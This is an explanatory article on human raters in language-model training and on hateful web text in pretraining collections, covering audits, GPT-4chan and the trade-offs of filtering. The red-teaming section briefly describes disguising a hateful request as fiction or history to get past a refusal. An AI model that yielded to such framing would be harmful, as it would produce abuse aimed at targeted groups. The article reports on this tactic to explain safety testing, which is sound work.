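# Human raters and harmful text in the training of language models

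## What do human raters do in the making of a language model?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and then train it further to answer people usefully and decline some requests. Human raters do most of their work in this second stage. A rater is a person whom a developer or its contractor pays to label, compare or rewrite text, or to provoke a model into producing it, for training or testing. Companies and journalists also call raters labellers, annotators, taskers, tutors and crowd workers.

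Some of the text that raters read is hateful, violent or sexually abusive, because somebody has to decide what a model should avoid. This work continues on recent models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic describes hiring workers through outside platforms to choose between replies, evaluate safety and test the model with deliberate attacks.

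### From next-word prediction to an assistant

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds the model the start of a passage. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable, and moves on to the next one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the Olmo 3 family of models, whose makers at the Allen Institute for AI released all the data and code. Nothing in the procedure marks a passage as true or decent, so the model is trained to predict a threat on a forum in the same way as an encyclopaedia entry.

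Pretraining produces a base model, which may continue a prompt instead of answering it. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives a well-known example. OpenAI prompted GPT-3, its 2020 base model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and GPT-3 produced four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable prediction, because on a web page such a request might well appear in a list of exercises, where the most likely next line is another exercise. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to the goal of training, since predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely".

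Newer base models still have trouble following instructions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found base models unreliable when given instructions alone, so it put three example question-and-answer pairs before each question. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked base models for lists of four properties, and more than half of the outputs were unusable even with one worked example in the prompt.

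Suppose a user asks a base model for a leaflet telling the families of one religious minority to leave a certain street before somebody hurts them. The model might write the leaflet. It might also continue with a forum thread of people agreeing, an indignant reply, or a news item about the police investigation. Any of these could follow such a request on the web.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes how the model answers. It usually begins with examples of good answers, which the model learns to predict as it earlier learned to predict web pages. Developers then train the model on judgements about which of two replies is better, and now also on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Post-training changes how a model behaves far more than what it knows. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model and the post-trained model did equally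 well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. Post-training also takes fewer resources than pretraining. OpenAI said that for its 2022 models it used under 2 per cent of the computation and data that pretraining did, and the largest Olmo 3 model took about 47 days of base training and 9 of post-training. The stages are no longer fully separate. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instructions and written-out reasoning into the later part of base training.

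### Five kinds of work

Human raters do several different jobs, which news stories tend to group together as "data labelling". In each job, raters read different text, and their work is used in a different part of the system.

| Work | What the rater sees | What the rater produces | What uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling for a safety classifier | A single passage and a list of categories | A category, often with a grade of severity | The safety classifier, a separate model that flags harmful text |
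| Writing model answers | A prompt | The reply that the assistant ought to give | The first step of post-training |
| Preference comparison | A prompt and two or more replies | A choice or a ranking | Usually a reward model, which scores replies during later training |
| Red-teaming | A chat window and a broad instruction | Attacks, and a record of which ones worked | Safety tests and further training |
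| Reviewing users' conversations | An exchange between a real user and a released model | A verdict on the request or the reply | Evaluation, the classifier, sometimes training |

Raters who label text for a safety classifier don't need to talk to the assistant. They would see the leaflet request as a passage on its own and choose a label for it. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the labeling scheme behind OpenAI's classifier. Hateful text that threatens or calls for violence gets the most serious label, and derogatory stereotypes get a less serious one. Two other labels cover acceptable text, one for neutral mentions of a group and one for hate speech quoted for commentary. The leaflet request would get the most serious label, but an article that reprinted the finished leaflet to condemn it would count as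 acceptable.

Such requests are rare. In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, about one in 6,000 (0.017 per cent) contained hateful threats. Raters who read prompts at random would label almost nothing but harmless text, so OpenAI gave them some random passages, some that the existing classifier scored high for a harmful category, and some that it scored near 0.5, where it was least sure. With this method, Markov and colleagues captured up to 22 times as much undesired text in rare categories as with random sampling. This helps the classifier, but it also means that raters read a much higher proportion of threats than users' prompts contain.

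Writing model answers is closer to authorship, because the rater composes the whole reply. For the leaflet request, that might be a refusal, a sentence of explanation and an offer to help with a quarrel between neighbours. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and the training set for this step held about 13,000 prompts. Raters write to the developer's instructions, which outsiders may guess wrongly. Where a user asked for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness while collecting training data. They asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only when judging the finished models.

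In a preference comparison, the rater judges replies written by the model. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine replies to a prompt; nine replies make 36 pairs. For the leaflet request, the rater might see a complete leaflet, a milder leaflet, a curt refusal and a refusal with reasons, and has to read both leaflets to rank them at the bottom. The contractors also answered yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it contained violence, denigrated a protected group or gave harmful advice. The rankings train the reward model, and the assistant then learns to produce replies that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

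People no longer make all of these comparisons. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), in 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, a large model's reply was simply counted as better than a small model's. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

Red-teamers have to invent harmful requests, such as the one for the leaflet, themselves. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States for Anthropic and asked them to make an AI assistant "behave badly". After each message the rater saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end of the conversation the rater graded the attack's success from 0 to 4. If the assistant refused the leaflet request, a rater might disguise it as a scene for a novel or a question about history. The project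 collected 38,961 attacks. It also used the raters' choices between replies to train a model that gives harmful replies low scores, so the same work was both red-teaming and preference comparison.

Developers also hire specialists for red-teaming. For GPT-4, OpenAI brought in more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, and used their findings to collect more training data, for example on refusing requests about dangerous chemicals.

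Raters start reviewing users' conversations after a model is released to the public. At this stage a real person has typed the leaflet request, possibly about a real street, and has read the reply. The rater judges whether the user broke the rules or whether the reply was good. To compare GPT-4 with its predecessor, OpenAI took 5,214 prompts from ChatGPT and from its service for software developers, and raters judged replies from both models without knowing which model wrote which. They would never have seen the leaflet request, because OpenAI first filtered out hate speech, sexual content and personal information. The classifier project involved searching the same company's traffic for exactly such prompts. Knowing that a company has people read its users' conversations therefore reveals little about what those people read, which depends on how the conversations are filtered first.

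Real conversations can also become training material. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that about 302,000 of the 2.1 million examples in Olmo 3's first step of post-training came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Anthropic (2026) says the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include feedback, bug reports and data that users have explicitly permitted for training.

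### Two meanings of calibration

People who work with raters use "calibration" to mean adjusting to a standard of human judgement. Markov and colleagues held regular calibration sessions to review borderline passages and cases where outside raters disagreed with OpenAI's own auditors, then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and more examples. In these sessions people adjust to the instructions, and post-training then adjusts the model to the judgements people made by following them. A model well calibrated in this sense refuses to write the leaflet but still helps a historian who asks what such leaflets contained.

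Statistical calibration is separate from manners. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which a model is calibrated if a fraction *p* of the predictions it makes with confidence *p* are correct. If a calibrated model answers a hundred quiz questions with 70 per cent confidence in each answer, about seventy answers should be right. A base model could write the leaflet without hesitation and still be very well calibrated on quiz questions.

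Base models are often calibrated, meaning that their confidence in an answer roughly matches how often they are right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found this across question-answering tasks and offered an explanation. If a model is 70 per cent confident on questions where it is right only 60 per cent of the time, lowering the probability of its top answers would improve its predictions of text. Pretraining rewards any such improvement that is easy to learn, so the gap between confidence and accuracy tends to close without anybody aiming for it.

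Post-training, which adjusts a model to raters' judgement, tends to make the model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. OpenAI compared the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to answers in multiple-choice questions with how often answers with a given probability were right. The two matched closely in the base model but much less well after post-training.

It is less clear how much the ratings themselves contribute to poor calibration. In the experiments of *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), training on example answers made calibration worse, and RLHF added little further harm. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that an RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated, but that changing its temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens all its probabilities together, largely fixed the problem. Both results are old, and developers have since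 published little to update them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no figures for statistical calibration in any of them.

### Where the harmful text comes from

The harmful text that raters read comes from users' prompts, model output and text scraped from the web. Markov and colleagues used all three. They had too few examples of text about self-harm, so they wrote templates with slots for the narrator, the time and the type of text, had GPT-3 write posts from the templates, and used the posts to start training both the classifier and the raters.

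Red-teamers also write harmful text themselves. In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues contrast them with content moderators, who review what others have posted. A red-teamer plays the malicious user and creates the distressing text together with the model, which Pendse and colleagues call "interactional labor". To test the leaflet request properly, a red-teamer has to think for a while like the person who would put the leaflet through people's doors. In lawsuits against Scale AI, a large American supplier of such work, raters have alleged that they had to converse with a chatbot about how to poison or murder someone (AFP, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, Dawn, 2025). Scale AI would not comment on the cases, but told AFP that it warns workers about such topics in advance and lets them stop a task at any time.

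Much of what the models produce comes from patterns in scraped text. A base model that can complete the leaflet fluently learned to do so in pretraining, from web pages on which people had written similar things in earnest.

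## How does harmful text from Reddit, imageboards and the wider web get into a model?

Harmful text gets into a base model because developers collect more web pages than anyone could read. Software gathers the pages and discards some of them using simple rules, and any hateful or obscene text that remains goes into pretraining. The rules differ between collections. For some collections, users of Reddit, an American discussion site, chose many of the pages.

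### How developers built the main collections

OpenAI built a collection of text called WebText for GPT-2, its 2019 model. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) write that much of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was unintelligible, and that paying people to sort a full crawl would have cost too much. They instead relied on sorting that Reddit's users had already done for free by posting links in communities, called subreddits, and voting on them. OpenAI's software followed links out of Reddit that had a score ("karma") of at least 3 and extracted the text of the linked pages. The researchers started with 45 million links and, after removing duplicates, Wikipedia articles and some junk, had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

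A score of 3 means that a handful of people found a page interesting, educational or funny, so abusive pages can reach that score in a subreddit devoted to abusing some group. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues note in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) that OpenAI partly guarded against this by blocking a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits.

OpenAI did not release WebText, so outside researchers used the same method and published the result as OpenWebText, with about 8 million English documents. Its links came from a different though overlapping period, and Gehman and colleagues found that the two collections shared only about 29 per cent of their documents.

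Common Crawl's software visits websites, saves what it finds without any voting, and publishes a new batch roughly every month. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), a Google paper, reports that this produces around 20 terabytes of text a month, most of it gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicates. The Google researchers cut the April 2019 batch down to about 750 gigabytes, which they named the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, and dropped pages with fewer than five sentences and pages containing any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". Because the word filter checks only for listed words, it would delete a sexual health page that used one of them but keep a politely worded leaflet telling a religious minority to leave the street.

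EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, combined 22 sources into The Pile, a dataset of 825 gibibytes of text (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021). A filtered portion of Common Crawl supplies 18 per cent of the training text, and OpenWebText2, a larger successor to OpenWebText, supplies another 10 per cent. Most of the rest is research papers, books, computer code and court opinions. An automatic check found a smaller share of profane words in The Pile as a whole than in its Common Crawl portion. Gao and colleagues thought it better to document objectionable content than to remove it, since what is appropriate depends on what a model is for.

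Common Crawl became the main source of training text for language models. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) reports that more than 80 per cent of GPT-3's tokens came from it. FineWeb, a newer public collection, draws on Common Crawl's monthly batches up to June 2025.

### Reddit posts, linked pages and imageboards

A model that has "learned from Reddit" may have learned from comments on the site or from pages elsewhere that its users recommended. WebText and OpenWebText contain the recommended pages, many of them news articles. Reddit users' own comments can enter training data when a crawler saves a public discussion thread like any other web page. Developers sometimes also add discussion text on purpose. The Pile includes comments from Hacker News, a forum about technology and start-ups, though they make up well under 1 per cent of it.

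Imageboards are forums where people post pictures and text, usually without a name. The best known is 4chan, where each board covers a subject. *Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes its "Politically Incorrect" board, /pol/, as a place where anonymity and a lack of accountability let people express extreme views freely. 4chan deletes its threads, and an occasional crawler can save only what is up at the time, so imageboards probably supply few pages to an ordinary crawl. Researchers who want a large amount of 4chan text can download an archive, such as the 134.5 million permanently removed /pol/ posts that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues published in *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020).

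Even a page that Common Crawl has saved may never reach a model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI companies' crawlers in an endless maze of generated text. Common Crawl captured 53 of these pages in 2025. Filtering kept all but one out of FineWeb, and the one that got through was as worthless as the others.

### How much harmful text the audits found

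Nobody can read 8 million documents to count the hateful ones, so every audit relies on an automatic detector. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API, a commercial service that estimates the probability that a text is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. They counted a document as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more. By that measure, 2.1 per cent of OpenWebText (about 170,000 documents) and 4.3 per cent of WebText (about 340,000) were toxic. OpenAI's list of blocked subreddits had evidently not made WebText cleaner than OpenWebText.

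Gehman and colleagues then looked up where on Reddit the links had appeared. At least 212,000 documents in OpenWebText, about 3 per cent, came from links shared on subreddits that Reddit later banned or had quarantined, meaning that it restricted access to them. WebText did not include its links, but the researchers could trace the documents it shared with OpenWebText. GPT-2's training data included at least 40,000 documents posted to r/The_Donald, a quarantined forum of Donald Trump's supporters, and 4,000 posted to r/WhiteRights, which Reddit banned. Some of these documents may be harmless, since users of a racist forum can also share sober news reports. On average, though, documents from the banned and quarantined subreddits were much more toxic than the others.

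Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, sampled a random 1 per cent of the files in Common Crawl's batch for late 2020. They kept 5.8 million pages after filtering by language and ran three hate-speech detectors over them. Two trained detectors flagged 4.0 and 5.2 per cent of pages, and a simple count of listed words flagged 6.4 per cent. The totals were similar, but the detectors caught different kinds of text. The word count caught racial slurs, one of the trained detectors also picked up debates about racial supremacy, and the other flagged many pornographic pages that described violence against particular ethnic groups. On sexual content, 1.4 per cent of pages contained at least three terms from a list drawn from adult websites.

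A detector that reacts to words will confuse a page promoting self-harm with a page for people trying to stop. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, therefore separates "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" ones, which report on or discuss it. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Two specialists labelled 491 pages by hand to check the sorting. They agreed with 87 per cent of GPT-4o's toxic labels, and GPT-4o found 79 per cent of the pages they had labelled toxic. It found only 61 per cent for hate and violence, partly because it misclassified news reports that quote hateful statements.

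*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) applied two more detectors to many public collections. The table shows the results from the paper's trained classifier alongside the others.

| Collection | Audit | What counted | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | Gehman and colleagues | Toxicity score of 0.5 or more | 4.3% |
| OpenWebText | Gehman and colleagues | Toxicity score of 0.5 or more | 2.1% |
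| OpenWebText | *What's In My Big Data?* | Toxicity, by a trained classifier | 16.5% |
| The Pile | *What's In My Big Data?* | Toxicity, by a trained classifier | 8.3% |
| C4 | *What's In My Big Data?* | Toxicity, by a trained classifier | 5.8% |
| C4 | Mendu and colleagues | Promotion of harm, judged by GPT-4o | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | Mendu and colleagues | Promotion of harm, judged by GPT-4o | 3.9% |
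| Common Crawl | Mendu and colleagues | Promotion of harm, judged by GPT-4o | 4.1% |
| Common Crawl | Luccioni and Viviano | Hate speech, by three detectors | 4.0–6.4% |

The two figures for OpenWebText differ eightfold, so none of these percentages is reliable as an exact amount. The lower figure relies on Perspective API, which found only about half of the toxic pages in a set that Mendu and colleagues had labelled by hand. Gehman and colleagues warn that such detectors also overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or is written in African American English. The audits deal almost entirely with English. They do support a rough estimate of a few documents in every hundred, which is a very large amount of text in a collection of billions of pages.

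The counts by Mendu and colleagues also give some idea of what C4's list of bad words achieved. Toxic sexual content made up 2.2 per cent of Common Crawl and 0.5 per cent of C4, while hate and violence made up 0.2 per cent of Common Crawl and 0.3 per cent of C4. Pornography uses a fairly predictable vocabulary, but people can express hatred in ordinary words.

### Why a good predictor learns the worst text too

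A few per cent might seem too little to matter, and one might hope that a model would treat it as noise. The arithmetic of pretraining works against that. A language model assigns a probability to a whole passage by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The penalty for each token in the training text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so it is small when that probability is high and large when the probability is near zero.

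Suppose that an opening, such as a complaint about the neighbours, occurs on 100 pages, and that the next word is a slur on three of them. A model that gives the slur a probability of 3 per cent receives a penalty of about 3.5 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.03) each time the slur occurs. A model that gives it a probability of 0.01 per cent receives a penalty of about 9.2 each time, or about 17 points more in total over the three pages. The second model can give slightly more probability to the words on the other 97 pages, but this lowers its total penalty by only about 3 points. Training therefore pushes its probability for the slur towards 3 per cent. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, including the frequencies of slurs.

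Software then generates the model's text by picking each new token according to those same probabilities. If the model gives the slur 3 per cent and the software samples from the probabilities unaltered, it will write the slur about three times in a hundred. Radford and colleagues state the general principle that a language model should be able to compute the probability of any string and also generate it.

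The probability a model gives to a slur depends on the preceding text. It is close to zero after the opening of an encyclopaedia article and high after ten abusive forum posts. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" because it adapted to the style and content of the text it was given to continue. So the model learns the abuse along with the contexts where it usually appears. A model need not learn the abuse if its training data contains none, because training penalises only failures to predict text in that data.

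### What early models did with it

Gehman and colleagues designed RealToxicityPrompts to measure how readily models produced toxic text. They took about 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, split evenly among four bands of toxicity score, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt, and Perspective API scored them. The five systems tested, all base models, were GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of CTRL, one for web text and one for Wikipedia-style text.

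Models given a toxic prompt had an 82 to 90 per cent chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25. With harmless prompts, the chance was 44 to 60 per cent, and 50 per cent for GPT-3. Some harmless prompts led every model to produce toxic text, including prompts that ended with an opening quotation mark or the words "full of". With no prompt, each model could be expected to produce something toxic within 100 attempts.

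The 50 per cent refers to the worst of 25 attempts, so a single reply was toxic much less often. The harmless prompts were also not typical sentences. Half of the sentences in the set scored as toxic when whole, but only about 22,000 of the first halves did, so more than a third of the 77,000 harmless prompts were the beginnings of toxic sentences. A model that continued these with toxic text was, in a sense, predicting correctly. The experiment shows that a harmless-looking prompt did not guarantee a harmless continuation, which mattered to anyone who planned to put a base model into an autocomplete tool. It doesn't measure how often ordinary users would have met abuse.

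Gehman and colleagues also gave GPT-2 extra pretraining on toxic documents from OpenWebText. Its chance of producing toxic text at least once in 25 unprompted attempts rose from 33 to 93 per cent. Extra pretraining on non-toxic documents instead lowered it to 9 per cent. The architecture was the same each time, so the difference came from the text. Clean text did not fully prevent toxic output, however. CTRL's Wikipedia setting was much less toxic than the others when it wrote without a prompt, but nearly as toxic when it had one to continue.

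These models date from 2018 to 2020. Mendu and colleagues ran a similar test on six small and medium-sized base models from 2024, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families, using 10,376 passages from their web sample. When the opening was toxic, 76 per cent of the completed passages were toxic, compared with 12 per cent when it was safe or merely on a sensitive topic. They had cut each passage at the point most likely to draw out something harmful, and GPT-4o's toxicity labels are open to dispute. For example, it gave a toxic label to a mild remark that microwave manufacturers had no interest in studying harm to health. Still, four years of progress in base models had not removed the tendency, and the goal of pretraining gave no reason to expect that it would.

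The extreme case is GPT-4chan, a model published in June 2022 by Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel. He made it by further training GPT-J, an open base model from EleutherAI, on more than 134.5 million posts from /pol/. The Next Web reported that figure, which matches the archive of Papasavva and colleagues. The model wrote like the board's users, with what Kilcher described as a mix of "offensiveness, nihilism, trolling, and deep distrust of any information whatsoever".

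Kilcher then let bots running the model post on /pol/ without telling its users. According to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days. Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic* reported that they wrote 15,000 on the busiest day, which Kilcher estimated was more than a tenth of all posts on the board. Users concluded that a bot was at work largely because the posts came so fast and appeared all over the board. People downloaded the model over 1,400 times before Hugging Face, which hosted it, cut off access. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning its deployment. Kilcher called it a prank on a board where people expect bots and foul language, and he challenged his critics to name an actual instance of harm.

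He also cited the model's slightly higher score than GPT-3's on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The Gradient pointed out that all the models involved did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so extra training that merely made a model forget things would raise its score towards chance.

GPT-4chan shows how completely a model can imitate its training text, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a few stray imageboard pages among billions of others, because Kilcher chose the text and used nothing else in the last stage of training. frzr-labs has since done the same with a newer model, Qwen 2.5, training it on over 2 million /pol/ threads to make *Yotsuba*. It grants access only to researchers and safety teams it can verify.

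### What developers disclose now

OpenAI described WebText in enough detail for outsiders to rebuild it, but published far less about GPT-4's training data. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open dataset of 3 trillion tokens, summarizes what OpenAI's report revealed. The data came from the internet and third-party providers, and most of it dated from before September 2021, but OpenAI did not disclose its size. OpenAI said it used word lists and classifiers like those built by Markov and colleagues to remove documents that broke its usage policies, such as erotic content. Human raters labeled the examples used to train those classifiers, so they helped select GPT-4's training data as well as correct its output.

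Some makers of open models publish more detail. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, 35 per cent of them from general web pages in English and 5 per cent from pages in other languages. The company started with 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and commercial providers, and removing exact duplicates left 97 billion. It then cut the general English text from about 101 trillion tokens to 47 trillion by removing near-duplicates, to 15 trillion by applying rules about the form of the text, and finally to 6.7 trillion, less than 7 per cent of the starting amount, by removing what a classifier rated as low in quality.

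Reflection also states that it filtered harmful content and personal information out of the pretraining data. This is separate from quality filtering, which mostly removes spam and boilerplate, because a page can be fluent and well organised but still vile. Reflection deliberately included some difficult cases when testing its quality classifier, such as well-written documents on taboo subjects.

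## Why not remove the harmful text before training?

Developers already remove some harmful text before training. OpenAI filtered GPT-4's training data, Reflection filtered Beam's, and Google's researchers dropped every page of C4 that contained a word on their blocklist. Up to a point, stricter filters leave raters with less to correct, because models trained on filtered text write less abuse. But filters also delete a lot of harmless text, much of it by or about minorities, and a model trained on little abuse is worse at recognising it. Filtering seems to work better on dangerous knowledge, such as the biology of pathogens, than on hatred and rudeness.

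### How the filters work

The crudest filter is a word list like C4's, which takes little computation to apply even to billions of pages but ignores context. Other filters exclude whole sources, as OpenAI's list of blocked subreddits did. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports that EleutherAI left some candidate sources out of The Pile because they were too toxic or explicit.

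A classifier scores each page based on the whole passage, and the software deletes pages that score above a threshold the developer chooses. The documentation for Perspective API, the toxicity detector used in most of the experiments below, recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that the score is a probability and does not measure severity. A text that scores 0.7 is therefore not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.5. A developer who lowers the threshold deletes pages on weaker suspicion, so more of the deleted pages will be harmless.

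Somebody has to read harmful text before a classifier can find it. The makers of the Perspective classifier trained it on comments from online forums that raters had marked for profanity, insults, threats and hostility towards identity groups. Longpre and colleagues note that the training data reflects those raters' values. Raters still read far less than they would if they sorted the web by hand, because once they have labelled a training set, the classifier can score an entire collection without them.

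### What filters remove by mistake

Jesse Dodge and colleagues studied C4, including its word list, in 2021. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) summarises their work as documenting that such lists suppress non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers, along with harmless mentions of body parts and identities.

In an audit published in June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues ran four filters over English sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned people's gender or regional origin. Two were word lists, including C4's, and two were classifiers. At least one filter flagged 72,659 of the sentences. Among these, C4's list had flagged 76.8 per cent of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those about cisgender people (people who are not transgender). It had flagged 61.4 per cent of those about women and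 47.3 per cent of those about men. The other list, made up of racist and misogynist slurs, flagged a slightly smaller share of sentences about transgender people than about cisgender people, because it contained no words for transgender people.

The audit also covered three guardrails, which are safety classifiers that check prompts and replies while people use a chatbot. All three flagged text about transgender people and women more often too. Filtering can therefore remove text about these groups from both the training data and the chatbot's answers.

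Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of what the guardrails flagged. One flagged sentence described how a doctor examines a wart. These figures probably exaggerate how often filters go wrong on ordinary web pages, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The students also disagreed with each other about 15 per cent of the time. All four filters also missed 2,948 sentences that one guardrail flagged for toxicity or harmful portrayals of groups.

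Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, measured what such mistakes do to a model. They trained versions of a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on C4 text filtered at different Perspective thresholds, and checked how well each version predicted text about different groups. Filtering made every version's predictions worse, but more so for some groups than others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, while the filtered models did worse on sentences about female actors. Predictions also worsened more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. African American English was already rare in C4, making up only 0.07 per cent of its documents by Dodge and colleagues' count.

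The cause lies partly in the labelled data. People who write abuse often name the group they are abusing, so words such as "gay" are unusually common in comments that raters mark as toxic. A classifier trained on those comments can learn to react to the word itself. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that several detoxification methods made models worse at handling language used by minorities, and they attributed this to accidental patterns of this sort. Better labels would therefore help, and Welbl and colleagues say that the trade-off may be avoidable if researchers can build less biased classifiers.

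### What else the model loses

Welbl and colleagues tested their models with the prompts that Gehman and colleagues had designed, counting how often at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic. They also tried filtering the output instead of the training data. Software generated up to four continuations, stopping at the first that a separate classifier passed. If none passed, it kept the one with the lowest toxicity score.

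| Method | Share of C4 kept | Toxic at least once, toxic prompts | Toxic at least once, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Remove pages scoring above 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Remove pages scoring above 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Remove pages scoring above 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |
| Filter the output only | 100% | 31% | 5% |

Filtering the training data worked, but filtering the model's output worked better, even compared with removing more than three quarters of the training text. The strictest training filter also made the model about as poor at predicting text as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered text, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1 to 34.9 per cent. The output filter also depended on human ratings, since its classifier had learned from comments that people had labelled.

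Longpre and colleagues tested whether filtering also makes a model worse at identifying toxic text. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4 and The Pile, then trained each one further on labelled examples of hate speech and tested it on new ones. The more toxic text they had filtered out, the less toxic text the model produced and the worse it was at identifying toxicity. On every dataset, the best detector came from the opposite filter, which removed the *least* toxic pages. A base model heavily filtered for toxicity is therefore a poor starting point for a company that wants to build a safety classifier from its own language model.

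Toxicity filtering also worsened answers to questions unrelated to toxicity. On C4, a threshold of 0.5 removed about a quarter of the text, several times the share counted as toxic in the audits. Average performance on question-answering tests fell by about 2 per cent. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller amount of training text might explain the drop. I doubt that it explains all of it, because a quality filter that removed just as much text improved the scores by about 1 per cent.

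Part of the reason may be that toxic pages can be useful training data. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents had higher text quality, on average, than documents with low toxicity. Books were the most toxic part of The Pile and among the best written. When the researchers left books out of the training data, the model produced less toxic text but got worse at identifying toxicity and answering questions.

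### Adding 4chan on purpose

If some toxic text helps a model recognise toxicity, it might also make the model easier to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding imageboard posts to clean training data.

Their reasoning starts from how a model stores what it learns. Inside the model, a passage becomes a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A feature of text, such as being toxic, often corresponds to a direction in that space. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for a feature *i*, whose direction is a vector vᵢ of length 1, by its closest neighbour:

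entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features *j*

Entanglement is 0 if a feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity is highly entangled, pushing the model away from it also pushes the model away from something unrelated. Toxicity is a rare feature in a heavily cleaned collection. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, Li and colleagues found that features rare in the training data were more entangled, and that adding examples of them reduced the overlap.

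For the main experiment, the researchers used Olmo-1B, an open design with about a billion parameters. They trained every model on the same amount of C4, which served as the clean text, and varied how much they added from Papasavva and colleagues' published archive of 4chan's /pol/ board. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models on each mixture. Each mixture contained between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens.

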